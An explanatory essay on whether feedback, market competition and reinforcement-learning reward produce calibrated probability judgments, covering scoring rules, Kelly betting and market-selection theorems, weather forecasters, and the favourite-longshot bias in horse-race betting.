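# Do repeated feedback and competition make trained AI agents well calibrated?

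## What calibration is, and why markets are said to produce it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events then happen. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 different days. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 700 of them. The paper also describes the usual laboratory finding that people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. In one well-known experiment, people were on average 72.4% sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions, and 63.8% of the answers were right. Psychologists call this overconfidence, and the reverse underconfidence.

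Many economists have doubted that such errors persist outside the laboratory, because people in markets see outcomes repeatedly, have their own money at stake, and face competitors who profit from their mistakes. If these conditions are enough to make people calibrated, similar conditions might be enough for AI systems, which developers now train on millions of attempts with a reward for each success.

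### Ten forecasts

Suppose it rains on six days out of ten, and three forecasters each give a probability of rain every morning.

| Day | Rain? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | yes | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | no | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | yes | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 7 | yes | 40% | 20% | 60% |
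| 8 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 9 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | no | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Forecaster A is calibrated. Rain fell on four of the five days at 80% and on two of the five at 40%. Forecaster B sorted the days in the same way but went too far in both directions. (Ten days are far too few to judge anyone by. A single miss at 70% proves nothing, as Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, point out, whereas 25 hits in 10,000 independent forecasts at 70% would prove a good deal.)

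The expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. Sort the $N$ forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities. Let group $k$ hold $n_k$ forecasts with average stated probability $f_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of those events that happened. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|f_k - o_k|.$$

B is off by 20 points in each group, so its ECE is 0.20. A and C both have an ECE of zero, although C only repeated how often it rains. ECE measures only calibration, so a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a perfect score without showing which days are more likely to be rainy. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) gives the example of a doctor who puts every unborn child's chance of being a boy at 50%. Markets can also be well calibrated but uninformative. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026)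 describes a hypothetical market that prices every team in every match at 50%, and another that gives one team in each match a 100% chance of winning and is wrong 1% of the time. The second market is useful and the first is not, even though the first is better calibrated.

C lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry one, with ties counting half. C scores 0.5, the same as chance. A and B both score 0.71, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts and B ranked the days in the same order as A.

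The Brier score covers both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $f_i$ and the outcome $d_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - d_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $f$ expects a score of $p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2$. This equals $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $f=p$. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. B's log loss is infinite because B once gave a probability of 100% to something that didn't happen.

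The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. With $\bar o$ for the overall share of events that happened, and with forecasts grouped so that all those in a group are identical, Lichtenstein and colleagues give the split for a single stated probability as

$$\text{Brier} = \bar o(1-\bar o) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar o)^2.$$

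The first term is base-rate uncertainty, which no forecaster controls. The second is miscalibration, and the third is discrimination, which the forecaster wants to be large.

| Forecaster | Base-rate uncertainty | + Miscalibration | − Discrimination | = Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

B knows something about rain and C knows nothing, but they score the same because B's overconfidence exactly offsets the benefit of B's knowledge. Real people show the same pattern. Yates and colleagues compared 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, with 44 students in Michigan on 29 general-knowledge questions. Their Brier scores were nearly identical, at 0.226 and 0.220. The Chinese group was clearly more overconfident but also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Answering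 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and more than a third of the Americans did no better than that.

### The case for market discipline

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, by the economist Armen Alchian (1950), is the classic version of the argument. It starts from the observation that nobody can maximise profit under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible results. Realised profit determines who stays in business, whether it came from reasoning or luck. In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the petrol can predict that only the cars on that road will still be moving after the others run out, even though no traveller knew where the petrol was or changed course.

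Milton Friedman gave the idea its best-known form in 1953. An economist can predict an expert billiard player's shots by treating him as if he had solved the equations of motion, because a player who could not get roughly the same results would not be an expert. Friedman thought businesses were similar, because those whose habits happen to match informed profit-seeking grow, while the others shrink unless someone keeps putting money in. He applied similar reasoning to currency traders. As the blog post *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarizes it, speculators who buy when a currency is overvalued and sell when it is undervalued lose money and soon leave the trade.

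Half a century later Steven Levitt and John List turned the point against laboratory psychology. Their article in *Science*, *Homo economicus Evolves* (2008), accepts that economic models can gain from psychology but warns that behaviour in the lab may be a poor guide to behaviour outside it. Elsewhere they list the differences: scrutiny by an experimenter, the lack of anonymity, the context, the stakes and the kind of people taking part. In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue that the disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Levitt and List themselves expect the direction of a laboratory effect to carry over even where its size does not. On that reading, experienced traders should be less overconfident than students, but not necessarily calibrated. Kessler and Vesterlund cite a review of 13 studies comparing professionals with students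 in standard laboratory games, in which the professionals came closer to economic theory in just one study. Most of those games did not test calibration, but the results give little reason to think that experience in a trade cures errors in general.

The market argument conflates three claims that need separate evidence: individuals learn from outcomes, people who misjudge lose their money, and better-informed traders correct the price.

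Alchian himself doubted the claim about learning. He argued that trial and error leads to the best action only if each trial can be compared with what the alternatives would have brought, and only if every step on the way is an improvement. A changing environment rules out the comparison. To illustrate the second condition, he described a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound, because it may have to climb down first.

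Supporters of the market argument often cite high stakes and frequent practice together, but Richard Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, observes that the two seldom coincide. Households buy milk twice a week, for example, but choose a career once or twice in a lifetime. Even practice with immediate cash rewards may not be enough. Thaler and Daniel Kahneman gave MBA students five guesses at a coin toss and a numbered chip, where a correct guess under heads paid $2 and one under tails paid $3. The best strategy is to put all five guesses on tails, and about half the students saw this at once. Over nine more rounds, with winners paid on the spot, only one of the others worked it out, and one student who had started correctly switched away. This is weak evidence about calibration, because Thaler never published the details and the students failed to choose well when they already knew the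 odds, but it does show that people may learn little from a run of wins and losses.

Part of the problem is the kind of information an outcome provides. Stone and Opel distinguish outcome feedback, from which a judge learns whether a particular judgment was right, from performance feedback, from which the judge learns something like "you were overconfident". Performance feedback works well. In a 1980 experiment that they describe, people answered 200 questions a session and then reviewed their own calibration graphs with the experimenter, and most of the improvement came after the first session. Markets rarely provide calibration graphs, so a bettor who wants one has to write down a probability for every bet and do the calculations.

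The claim that misjudgment costs people their money doesn't depend on anyone learning, as the travellers from Chicago show. But Alchian's survivors are only better than their actual competitors, who may be bad. Survivors may also be lucky. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Without knowing how many people started, a long winning record is weak evidence of skill. Losses also don't always remove people with poor judgment, since a gambler with a salary can lose every month and keep playing.

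Traders can correct a mistaken price if enough of them know better and have the money to act on it. In finance, they must also be able to sell short, that is, to bet on a fall. Everyone else may remain as badly calibrated as before. This claim is behind the enthusiasm for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. According to Bloomberg Government's essay *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026), 22 economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Robert Shiller, wrote in *Science* in 2008 that the prices of such contracts could improve forecasts of elections, printer sales and even the weather.

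Prices can go wrong all the same. Thaler describes an American investment fund with the ticker symbol CUBA that owned no Cuban securities. When President Obama announced in December 2014 that he would relax relations with Cuba, its shares jumped from a discount of 10 to 15% to a premium of 70% over the assets it held, and a substantial premium lasted for months. In a field closer to forecasting, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, report a failure that their title states in full. Friedman's currency argument has a gap too: Ljungqvist, in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, constructs a model in which speculators make exchange rates more volatile when shocks to money growth persist. (With passing shocks, Friedman's conclusion holds.)

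So a market can produce an accurate price even if its traders are badly calibrated, and it can bankrupt those with the worst judgment without anyone's judgment improving. People can also learn to be well calibrated without a market.

### Weather forecasters

Rain forecasters are the standard example of that last case, because they state a probability every day and find out the next day whether it rained. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. On average, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by only 0.03 for the period just after each forecast and 0.05 for the most distant period. Almost no other group in their review was nearly as well calibrated.

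Other results were less impressive. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability range. Murphy and Robert Winkler reported the same bias in 1974, in 7,188 forecasts from Seattle and Great Falls, Montana. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the Salt Lake City forecasters were hedging, because people forgive a forecast that has them carry an umbrella for nothing more readily than one that leaves them soaked. If so, the feedback that influenced the forecasters was public complaints, and it made their probabilities less accurate.

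Murphy attributed the Weather Bureau's better results to years of practice with probabilities and to the forecasts being real ones made on the job. The 1976 review leaves the cause open, because training, instructions or the subject matter might also explain them. Weather certainly makes calibration easier to learn, because forecasters face the same question every day, get the answer within hours, and already give their forecasts as numbers that someone can check. Market selection did not produce this calibration, because no forecaster goes bankrupt and no rival bets against the forecast.

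### Reward as a kind of winnings

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial, error and reward. The system has a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, an action is the next piece of text. The system acts, and a program or a person scores the result with a number, the reward. An update then changes the policy so that actions with more reward become more likely. In the simplest methods the change is

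$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the system, $\alpha$ for the step size, $r$ for the reward, $b$ for a benchmark such as the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Actions that did better than the benchmark gain probability and the others lose it. Developers repeat this a great many times.

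A reward in reinforcement learning (RL) is much like a bettor's winnings. Both come after the act and depend on the outcome, and neither shows what the right probability was. A bettor who backs a team at even odds wins the same sum whether he thought its chance was 55% or 95%, and a model that gets one point for a correct answer gets it whether it was nearly certain or guessing. The RL update also resembles Alchian's selection, because success counts only relative to what was actually tried, and the reasons for it do not matter. But RL does not move money from worse judges to better ones, as a market does. It changes the system that made the mistake, so it is closer to individual learning than to bankruptcy.

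Evidence about markets, people and machines is easy to mix up because calibration can refer to four different things: a market price, the probability a person states, the confidence a language model states, and the probabilities the model assigns to words as it writes. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and trades at 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. A language model can write that it is 90% sure of an answer, but this stated confidence may not match the probabilities it assigns to words.

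An action can also imply a belief. A poker player who puts in 50 chips to compete for a pot that already holds 100 must win at least one time in three to break even, so a player who cares only about chips and makes that call is acting as if the chance of winning is at least a third. The same player may later say the chance was one in five. Years of play might correct the player's calls without making the stated estimates any more accurate.

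## How losses shift money toward better probability judgments

For a bettor who stakes strictly according to their beliefs, there is an exact formula for what misjudgment costs. The staking rule comes from John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 what share of one's money to risk on each of a long series of bets so that the money grows as fast as possible. Suppose a contract costs $m$ dollars and pays one dollar if an event happens, and the bettor believes the event has probability $p$, which is higher than $m$. Kelly staking puts the fraction

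$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of the bettor's money on the event. (If $p$ is lower than $m$, the bettor takes the other side by the same rule.) At a price of 50 cents, someone who believes 60% stakes a fifth of their money, so a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. In general a win multiplies it by $p/m$ and a loss by $(1-p)/(1-m)$. Either way, the factor is the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the probability the price gave to it.

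Because gains and losses multiply, the typical long-run result depends on the average logarithm of these factors. Write $p^*$ for the true probabilities, $p$ for the bettor's and $q$ for the market's. The expected growth per bet is

$$g = \sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{q(x)} - \sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} = D(p^*\|q) - D(p^*\|p).$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D(p^*\|p)$ is the extra log loss a forecaster can expect from stating $p$ when the true probabilities are $p^*$. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula as background to a test of AI agents on football betting. The formula subtracts the bettor's error from the market's, so a bettor makes money by being closer to the truth than the price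 is.

Take an event with a true chance of 60% that the market prices at 50%.

| Bettor's belief | Stake | Growth per bet | 100 dollars after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | +0.015 | 450 |
| 60% | 20% | +0.020 | 749 |
| 65% | 30% | +0.015 | 437 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.002 | 78 |

The 70% bettor is right that the event is underpriced and wins six bets in ten, but still slowly loses money. The 65% bettor is miscalibrated but makes a good profit. A bettor breaks even with a belief of about 69.5%, which by this measure is as far from the truth as the market's 50%.

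The cost of a misjudgment therefore depends on who else is betting. If the market priced the same event at 80%, the 70% bettor would bet against it and grow at 0.082 per bet, four times as fast as the calibrated bettor in the table. When two people bet at the same prices, those prices don't affect how fast one's wealth grows relative to the other's. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that the logarithm of their wealth ratio grows in the long run at the difference between their divergences from the truth. But after 100 bets there is still about a 30% chance that the 65% bettor is richer than the 60% bettor, and it takes some 1,500 bets to bring that down to 2 or 3%.

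Under the formula, losses depend on knowledge as well as calibration. In the ten-day rain example, the calibrated but uninformative Forecaster C would lose about 8% of their money a day by betting at prices equal to Forecaster A's 80% and 40%. Someone who sorted the days as A did but exaggerated, saying 90% and 30%, would lose only about 3% a day. Forecaster B, who said 100% on each of the first five days, would bet everything on rain and have nothing left after the fifth day, which was dry.

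### Proofs that accurate traders end up with the money

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyze a market where everyone uses Kelly staking. The price at which all the bets balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money. Suppose two traders have equal money and fixed beliefs of 60% and 80%, so the price is 70%. If the event happens, the 80% trader's share of the money rises to 57%, which raises the price to 71.4%. If it doesn't, that share falls to a third and the price falls to 66.7%.

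This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a set of hypotheses. The rule multiplies the weight on each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Here each trader is a hypothesis and the trader's money is the weight. Blume and Easley (2006) write in *The Market Organism* that "the market is a Bayesian learner." Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a true chance of 50%. After 15 rounds the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those who put its chance at about two-thirds. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency almost perfectly.

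They also prove a bound that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen to make the market do badly. If a trader starts with a share $w$ of the money, the market's total log loss can exceed that trader's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. This is because the trader's final share is $w e^{L-L_i}$, where $L$ is the market's total loss and $L_i$ is the trader's, and a share cannot exceed 1. With 100 traders who start with equal shares, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most 4.6, which is negligible per bet after a few thousand bets.

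The model assumes that nobody tries to move the price and that the operator takes no cut. In practice, the operator's cut matters a good deal. If it raised the price of each side of the bet in the table from 50 cents to 52.5, the calibrated bettor's growth would drop from 0.020 to 0.011.

Most investors don't use Kelly staking, and they spend some of their money instead of reinvesting all of it. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that when traders choose how much to save and are equally patient, those who predict accurately still prosper and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to all complete markets, where traders can buy a contract on every possible event. In their model, survival depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk.

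*Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), gives the intuition. When traders have different fixed beliefs, each thinks almost every long-run history the others expect is impossible. Each therefore sells any claim to wealth in those histories in exchange for more wealth in the histories they expect. In the end, only the trader with correct beliefs still holds claims to wealth in the history that occurs.

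These proofs assume a finite number of kinds of trader, who live forever in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. In this setting, Easley and colleagues prove that a trader keeps a lasting share of the wealth only if their log wealth never falls behind a rival's by more than some fixed amount. Even an investor whose probabilities converge on the truth can lose everything to a rival whose probabilities converge faster, because the small shortfalls add up without limit. In the paper's model, this happens to standard learning algorithms when they compete with a Bayesian who starts from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. If the list contains only approximations of the truth, however close, the Bayesian loses everything instead.

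### Where the proofs break down

The condition on patience matters because a more patient trader can win with less accurate beliefs. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley rank traders by the logarithm of their discount factor, which is the value they put on consumption next period relative to consumption now, minus the divergence of their beliefs from the truth. Suppose the true chance is again 60%. A trader who believes 60% and values next year at 95% of this year scores −0.051. A trader who believes 70% and values next year at 98% scores −0.043. The second trader has the higher score and ends up with all the wealth, so the price settles at 70%. The accurate trader would have won if both had been equally patient, so defenders of market selection can answer that this is a result about saving. That answer helps only if patience and accuracy happen to go together.

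In incomplete markets, where some events have no contract, accurate traders may save less because they are accurate. Blume and Easley's survey describes optimists who bid up an asset's price so far that rational traders see little point in investing and spend more now. Spending is the right choice for them, but it shrinks their share of the wealth until it is negligible. Sandroni replies that accurate traders with logarithmic utility keep their advantage even in incomplete markets. Such traders maximise expected log wealth, as Kelly bettors do, so the reply covers only people who already invest for maximum growth.

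How much risk a bettor takes makes a similar difference. A calibrated bettor who stakes 40% on the event in the table loses money exactly as fast as the 70% bettor. If the 70% bettor halves every stake, they put down 20%, like the calibrated bettor, and their money grows at the maximum rate. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount is the same as full Kelly staking with the belief $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)m$. Serious bettors do stake less than the full Kelly amount. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, did so because his estimates might be off.

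If both bettors halve their stakes, the overconfident one's wealth grows faster, at 0.020 per bet compared with 0.015 for the calibrated one. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, found a similar result in a model of investors who misjudge how risky their assets are. These investors take too much risk and consume more than rational investors, yet with a probability close to one they end up with a high share of total wealth.

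Blume and Easley object that prices in that model are fixed from outside, so the two groups don't trade with each other. If the misjudging investors became rich, they would push prices toward their own beliefs, and the rational investors could profit from the mispricing. The objection also applies to the betting example. Once the 70% bettor owned most of the money, the price would be close to 70%, and the calibrated bettor would profit by betting against it.

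In an earlier model where prices do respond, noise traders, who trade on worthless signals as if they were information, can earn more than rational investors (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989, *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*). Two assets pay the same safe dividend, but one is in fixed supply and the noise traders' opinion of it changes unpredictably. Everyone invests for one period and then has to sell to the next generation, so a rational investor who buys the fixed-supply asset when it is cheap may have to sell when opinion is even worse. Rational investors therefore hold back, which lowers the price and raises the return to anyone who does hold the asset. Noise traders who are moderately optimistic on average hold more of it, and so collect more of the reward for a risk they created. If they are too optimistic, they push the price up and lose the advantage. They also lose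 some of their return because they buy most eagerly when other noise traders are buying.

The standard reply is that a high expected return doesn't ensure survival, which the paper concedes. At even odds, the 70% bettor stakes 40% and has expected wealth growth of 8% per bet, against 4% for the calibrated bettor. After 100 bets, the 70% bettor's average wealth is about 2,200 times the starting sum, against 50 times for the calibrated bettor. But a few enormous fortunes make up nearly all of that 2,200-fold average, and the typical 70% bettor has lost money. The 1989 model is therefore better evidence that misjudgment can distort prices and earn high average returns than that it lasts.

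Overconfidence can also raise a speculator's profits by leading a rival to trade less. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, model two informed speculators whose trades each move the price. An overconfident speculator is committed to trading aggressively, so the other does best to trade less, much as a firm cuts production when its only competitor has committed to a large output. The overconfident speculator may then earn more than the rational one, and more than they would have earned by being rational. For some parameter values, two competing funds both hire overconfident managers even though both would be better off if neither did.

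A defender of selection can reply that two speculators are hardly a competitive market, and that the theorems assume traders too small to move prices. That reply seems right for a large stock exchange but less so for a thinly traded contract. The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen ran laboratory markets with eight traders each. Among experienced traders, overconfidence was associated with higher profits in two of the four information settings, but with lower profits in the most realistic one, where nobody knew how good the others' information was. Each main version of the experiment had only two sessions with experienced traders, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

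The last exception is the arrival of new traders. De Long and colleagues note that new noise traders keep arriving, even if those who lose their money leave. Newcomers may also copy the wrong people. In the 1989 model, noise traders can persist indefinitely if new investors imitate whoever earned the highest returns, but they dwindle to almost nothing if new investors imitate whoever did best after allowing for risk.

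*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market that accurate traders leave too, because they die before their better beliefs have had time to earn them money. The people who set the price are rich because they were right in the past. The reply to both papers is that the problem depends on short horizons. De Long and colleagues themselves find that prices approach the correct values as investors become able to wait longer. But this doesn't improve the judgment of newcomers, who may well be most of the customers in a betting market.

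### Better prices without better judges

Someone who loses money by misjudging probabilities can leave the market, bet less, or form better beliefs. The price improves in all three cases, but the bettor learns only in the third. Betting less is easy to mistake for learning. A bettor who believes an event has a 70% chance and halves their stakes after a bad month will then bet the ideal amount, at least while the price stays at 50%, but will still say 70% when asked.

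Selection doesn't always improve the price, either. Suppose two bettors start with equal money, one believes an event has a 50% chance, the other believes 70%, and the true chance is 60%. The price starts at exactly 60% because their errors cancel. But if both bet full Kelly stakes, the first bettor eventually takes all the money, because 50% is slightly closer to the truth by the measure that determines long-run growth in wealth. The price then ends up at 50%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes how a market that selects the single most accurate trader loses whatever accuracy it had gained from opposite biases.

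More cautious betting avoids this. If both traders halve their stakes, then when one is nearly broke, the price is close to the other's belief. The nearly broke trader is in effect betting on the true 60% against that price, and so recovers. Both traders survive with their wrong beliefs, and the price stays between those beliefs. Kets, Pennock and colleagues analyse repeated betting markets with such cautious strategies in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*.

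*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) gives an extreme example of a market whose prices become correct even though its skilled traders can lose everything. An urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents before every draw. Unskilled traders never look, and each sticks forever to one probability of red, with at least one trader holding each possible value. The share of red balls gradually settles at a level that nobody could have predicted, and the unskilled traders whose probability happens to match it become rich. If traders are not too averse to risk, the unskilled as a group also save more than the skilled, who eventually lose all their wealth.

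Wang and colleagues found a milder version in laboratory markets with people. In each of 14 paid rounds, the 112 participants, mostly undergraduates, saw coloured balls that hinted at whether an asset would pay 300 or 100, then traded it for three minutes. Prices generally moved toward the value implied by the traders' combined information, and did so more reliably when the traders had taken part before. But trading did not substantially reduce overconfidence, which the researchers measured by comparing the profit rank traders expected with the rank they got. They could not run the same test on stated probabilities, because the combined information usually made the answer almost certain and left little room for overconfidence after trading.

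## How well betting and prediction market prices match outcomes

Prices are easier to check for calibration than people are, because racetracks and exchanges keep records of millions of prices. The first step is to convert the prices into probabilities.

American racetracks use a pari-mutuel system, in which all the money bet on a race goes into a pool, the track takes a percentage, and the people who backed the winner divide the rest. If bettors put $12,000 on a three-horse race and the track takes 16%, the people who backed the winner divide $10,080.

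| Horse | Money bet | Payout per $1 if it wins | 1 ÷ payout | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6,000 | $1.68 | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| B | $4,500 | $2.24 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| C | $1,500 | $6.72 | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| Total | $12,000 | | 119.0% | 100.0% |

A bet breaks even on average if the horse's chance of winning is one divided by the payout per dollar bet. These break-even chances add up to 119% because the track takes a cut, and dividing each by 1.19 removes the effect of the cut. In a pool, the result is each horse's share of the money bet. Racetracks usually quote the profit instead of the payout, so Horse C's odds are 5.72/1. Odds of $O$/1 have a break-even probability of $1/(O+1)$.

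The same calculation works for a bookmaker's odds only if the bookmaker takes the same margin on every horse. If the margin is larger on horses that are unlikely to win, the implied probabilities for those horses come out too high, even when everybody knows the true chances. Exchanges have a smaller version of the problem. If a contract that pays $1 costs 63 cents for "yes" and 39 cents for "no", the prices add up to $1.02, and the implied probability of "yes" is 63/102, or about 62%.

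### Favourites and longshots

*Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) compared the odds in 1,386 American races from 1947 with how often the horses won. On average the odds were close to right, which Griffith took as a sign of the bettors' skill. But horses whose odds implied less than about a 16% chance of winning won less often than implied, and horses with a higher implied chance won more often. In races from August 1934, Griffith found the same pattern, with the dividing point at 18%. It is now called the favourite-longshot bias, where a longshot is a horse that is unlikely to win.

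*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses official records of every horse start in United States races from 1992 to 2001, about 6.4 million in total. Betting the same amount on every favourite would have lost 5.5% of the money bet. Bets on random horses would have lost 23%, and bets on horses at 100/1 or longer would have lost 61%.

How badly calibrated the odds are depends on the measure used. If the track takes 17%, a horse at 100/1 has an implied probability of about 1 in 120, but a loss of 61% on such bets means that these horses win only about once in 260 races. The implied probability is more than twice the true one, yet the gap is only 0.4 percentage points. A favourite with an implied probability of 40% would win about 46% of the time if bets on it lost 5.5%. Because ECE measures error in percentage points, the error on the favourite would count more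 than ten times as much, although people who back longshots lose far more per dollar.

The bias has hardly changed since Griffith's time, and Snowberg and Wolfers found it equally clear in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones. The known exceptions are a few thousand races in Hong Kong and Japan. The bias lasts partly because there is no simple way to make money from it. A bettor who backs every favourite still loses 5.5%, because the track's cut is larger than the error in the price. Competition can be expected to remove only errors larger than the cut.

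### Misjudged chances or a taste for risk

People might overpay for longshots because they think longshots win more often than they do. Or they might know the chances perfectly well and enjoy a small shot at a large prize. Snowberg and Wolfers turn these into two models, each with a single typical bettor. In the misperception model, the bettor cares only about expected money but treats a true chance $p$ as a different number $\pi(p)$. In the risk-loving model, the bettor knows $p$ but gets a satisfaction $U(O)$ from winning at odds of $O$/1 that grows faster than the winnings. If the bettor is willing to bet on any horse, then

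$$\pi(p) = \frac{1}{O+1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad U(O) = \frac{1}{p}.$$

Either curve can fit the odds on single horses exactly, so those odds can't distinguish between the models. But their predictions differ for compound bets such as the exacta, where the bettor names the first two horses in order.

Suppose Horse A is at 4/1 and Horse B is at 9/1, ignoring the track's cut. A bettor in the misperception model works out the chance of an exacta one step at a time. The bettor gives A a 1 in 5 chance of winning. If A wins, B's chance of coming second is its 10% out of the remaining 80%, or 1 in 8. The chance of A first and B second is therefore 1 in 40, or odds of 39/1. The reverse order comes to 1 in 45, or 44/1. In the American data, the average odds for such pairs are also 39/1 and 44/1. A risk-loving bettor would accept shorter odds than these, because a bet that wins so rarely has the same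 appeal as a bet on a single longshot.

Snowberg and Wolfers made the comparison for exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order).

| Bet | Number | Average error, risk-loving model | Average error, misperception model | Misperception model closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34% | 28% | 58% of bets |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39% | 36% | 54% of bets |
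| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57% | 71% of bets |

The misperception model predicts better than the risk-loving model in every comparison, but its predictions are still far off, especially for trifectas. A stricter test used exacta and quinella prices together to estimate the probability that, of the two horses that finished first and second, the favourite won. Across 60,288 races, the misperception model's estimates were positively related to the actual results, while the risk-loving model's were negatively related to them and so were worse than using no model.

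This is good evidence against a simple taste for risk, but weaker evidence that bettors misjudge probabilities, for two reasons. First, Snowberg and Wolfers note that $\pi(p)$ can also describe a preference, in which people know that a chance is 1% but give it more weight than that when they decide. Second, the test assumes that bettors judge a combination step by step. Bettors who misjudged the chance of the whole combination directly would produce the same prices as risk-loving bettors, so their mistakes would look like a taste for risk in this test.

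### Rival explanations

If bettors do misjudge longshots, decades of results haven't corrected them. One possible explanation, which Snowberg and Wolfers trace to work from 1985 and 1997, is that bettors ignore some of the feedback they get, dismissing a fixed share of their losses as flukes caused by wet ground or a jockey's mistake. If they ignore one loss in ten, a horse that wins 1% of the time seems to win 1.11% of the time, which is 11% too high, while a horse that wins 80% of the time seems to win 81.6%, only 2% too high. The overestimate is larger for longshots because they lose more often.

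The economists Etan Green, Haksoo Lee and David Rothschild attribute the bias to the racetracks instead. Before betting opens, a track publishes its own forecast of the odds, called the morning line. They argue that these forecasts overstate the chances of longshots and understate those of favourites, and that inexperienced bettors misjudge the odds because they believe them. If so, a more honest morning line would help those bettors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appears where there is no morning line. Griffith cites a 1948 experiment in which people bidding for gambles overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones.

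Disagreement among bettors can produce the bias even if their estimates are right on average, as the economist Mukhtar Ali showed in 1977. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of beating the only other horse. Bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, each bets the same amount on whichever horse looks better value, and the track takes nothing. The odds settle when the favourite has 71.4% of the money, because 71.4% of bettors put its chance above 71.4% and so back it. The longshot's implied probability is then 28.6%, although its true chance and the bettors' average estimate are both 20%.

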